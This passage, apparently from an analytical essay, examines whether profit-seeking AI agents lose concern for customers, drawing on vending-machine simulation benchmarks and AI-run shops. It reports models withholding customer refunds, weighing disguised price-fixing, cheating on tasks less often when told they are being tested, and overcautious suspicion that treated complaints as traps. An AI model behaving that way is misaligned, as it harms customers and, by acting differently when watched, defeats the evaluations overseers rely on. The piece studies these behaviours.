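The third is the hardest to separate from indifference. The agent's choice depends on *w*, the weight it gives to people's interests, as in the example of the city's electricity, but also on *q*, the chance it gives that the customer is real. It will keep her refund when

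profit from keeping it > *q* × *w* × harm to her

Suppose the refund is $3.50 and losing it would do her $5 worth of harm, counting the annoyance. An agent that is sure she is real will keep the money if *w* is below 0.7. An agent that cares about real customers as much as about its own profit will keep the money if *q* is below 0.7. Someone who sees only the unpaid refund can't tell which agent wrote the email.

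Fable 5's reasoning suggests a low *q*. When it considered not paying a customer, it noted that "customers are part of the simulation anyway". But the dollars were simulated too, and it kept trying to earn them. From its point of view, the score that somebody at Andon Labs would read was real. So the excuse fits a model that has learned to care about scores better than it fits one that merely recognized the simulation.

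Fable 5 also didn't think a simulation made everything permissible. In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs thinks models want to misbehave if training has rewarded it, but don't want to think of themselves as bad, so they look for a justification. I find this plausible, although a model's written reasoning may not reliably show why it acts.

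Suspicion can also make a model behave better. By November, Fable 5.2 remembered reading about the benchmark, according to a Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It thought a supplier's closure was a trap and customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40 per cent more than necessary for the same goods. It came twelfth with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of the poor result.

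*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different kind of test, in which models were given a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment on one task, but it means that a clean result from Fable 5.2 could reflect a guess that it is being tested.

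The problem probably isn't limited to vending machines. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released with Fable 5.2. In 43 per cent of the audit's transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic says little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, which cheema criticises.

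The model may be role-playing, since its instructions give it the name Charles Paxton and a business to run. People who lie in a board game can be honest at work, and a model that has read a lot about hard bargaining may be writing a character who bargains hard. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, which might fit a trader with a few scruples. Andon Labs tentatively suggests instead that the model refuses misconduct when it is easy to detect, since price-fixing and small lies are harder to spot than outright fraud.

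Petersson objects to the comparison with games because people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models can do so reliably. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports the same argument from Andon Labs. Even if the agent is only acting greedy, the customer still loses her $3.50. A company that puts an agent in charge of its shops will also give it a role, with a name, a job and a profit target, and the agent will take on whatever character the model associates with that role.

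The best evidence that the goal of making money displaces concern for people comes from So's trials, because they varied the mandate itself. Vending-Bench is less direct evidence, since every agent on its leaderboard is trying to maximise its balance. Andon Labs could ask the same models to run a decent business that covers its costs, and see how many more refunds they pay. El and Zou's results suggest that training can displace concern as well as instructions can, because their models kept deceiving people after training had made it a habit.

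The evidence as a whole suggests that displacement is real but partial, and that role and suspicion make it larger in some models and smaller in others. None of this requires complete indifference, because a model with some concern for a customer could still withhold $3.50 if money was the only thing anyone had told it to care about. That isn't very reassuring, since the slight kindness Christiano hopes for would have to survive much larger temptations.

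### Shops with real customers

Real shops involve real people, so an agent's behavior there can't be excused on the grounds that nobody is there. So far, these shops have mostly tested whether agents can run a business at all. In Stockholm, Andon Labs leased a café and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a busy first two weeks. Another AI-run shop, in San Francisco, had no customers when a reporter visited in September and was losing money fast.

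Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* moved the competition into the real economy at the end of November. Three models each devised and started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that every business lost money.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
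| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini's entry, Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Claude's businesses included personalised Christmas products and same-day funeral programmes. GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, largely because it spent only about $65 per business on advertising.

The agents made only twelve sales in total, so there is almost nothing to learn here about how they treat customers. Andon Labs had also prohibited much of the behaviour that worried it in the simulations. The agents couldn't send unsolicited messages, had to make refunds easy, and had to deliver within 24 hours. At least while Andon Labs enforces these rules, an agent pays the $3.50 whether or not it cares about the person who asked for it.
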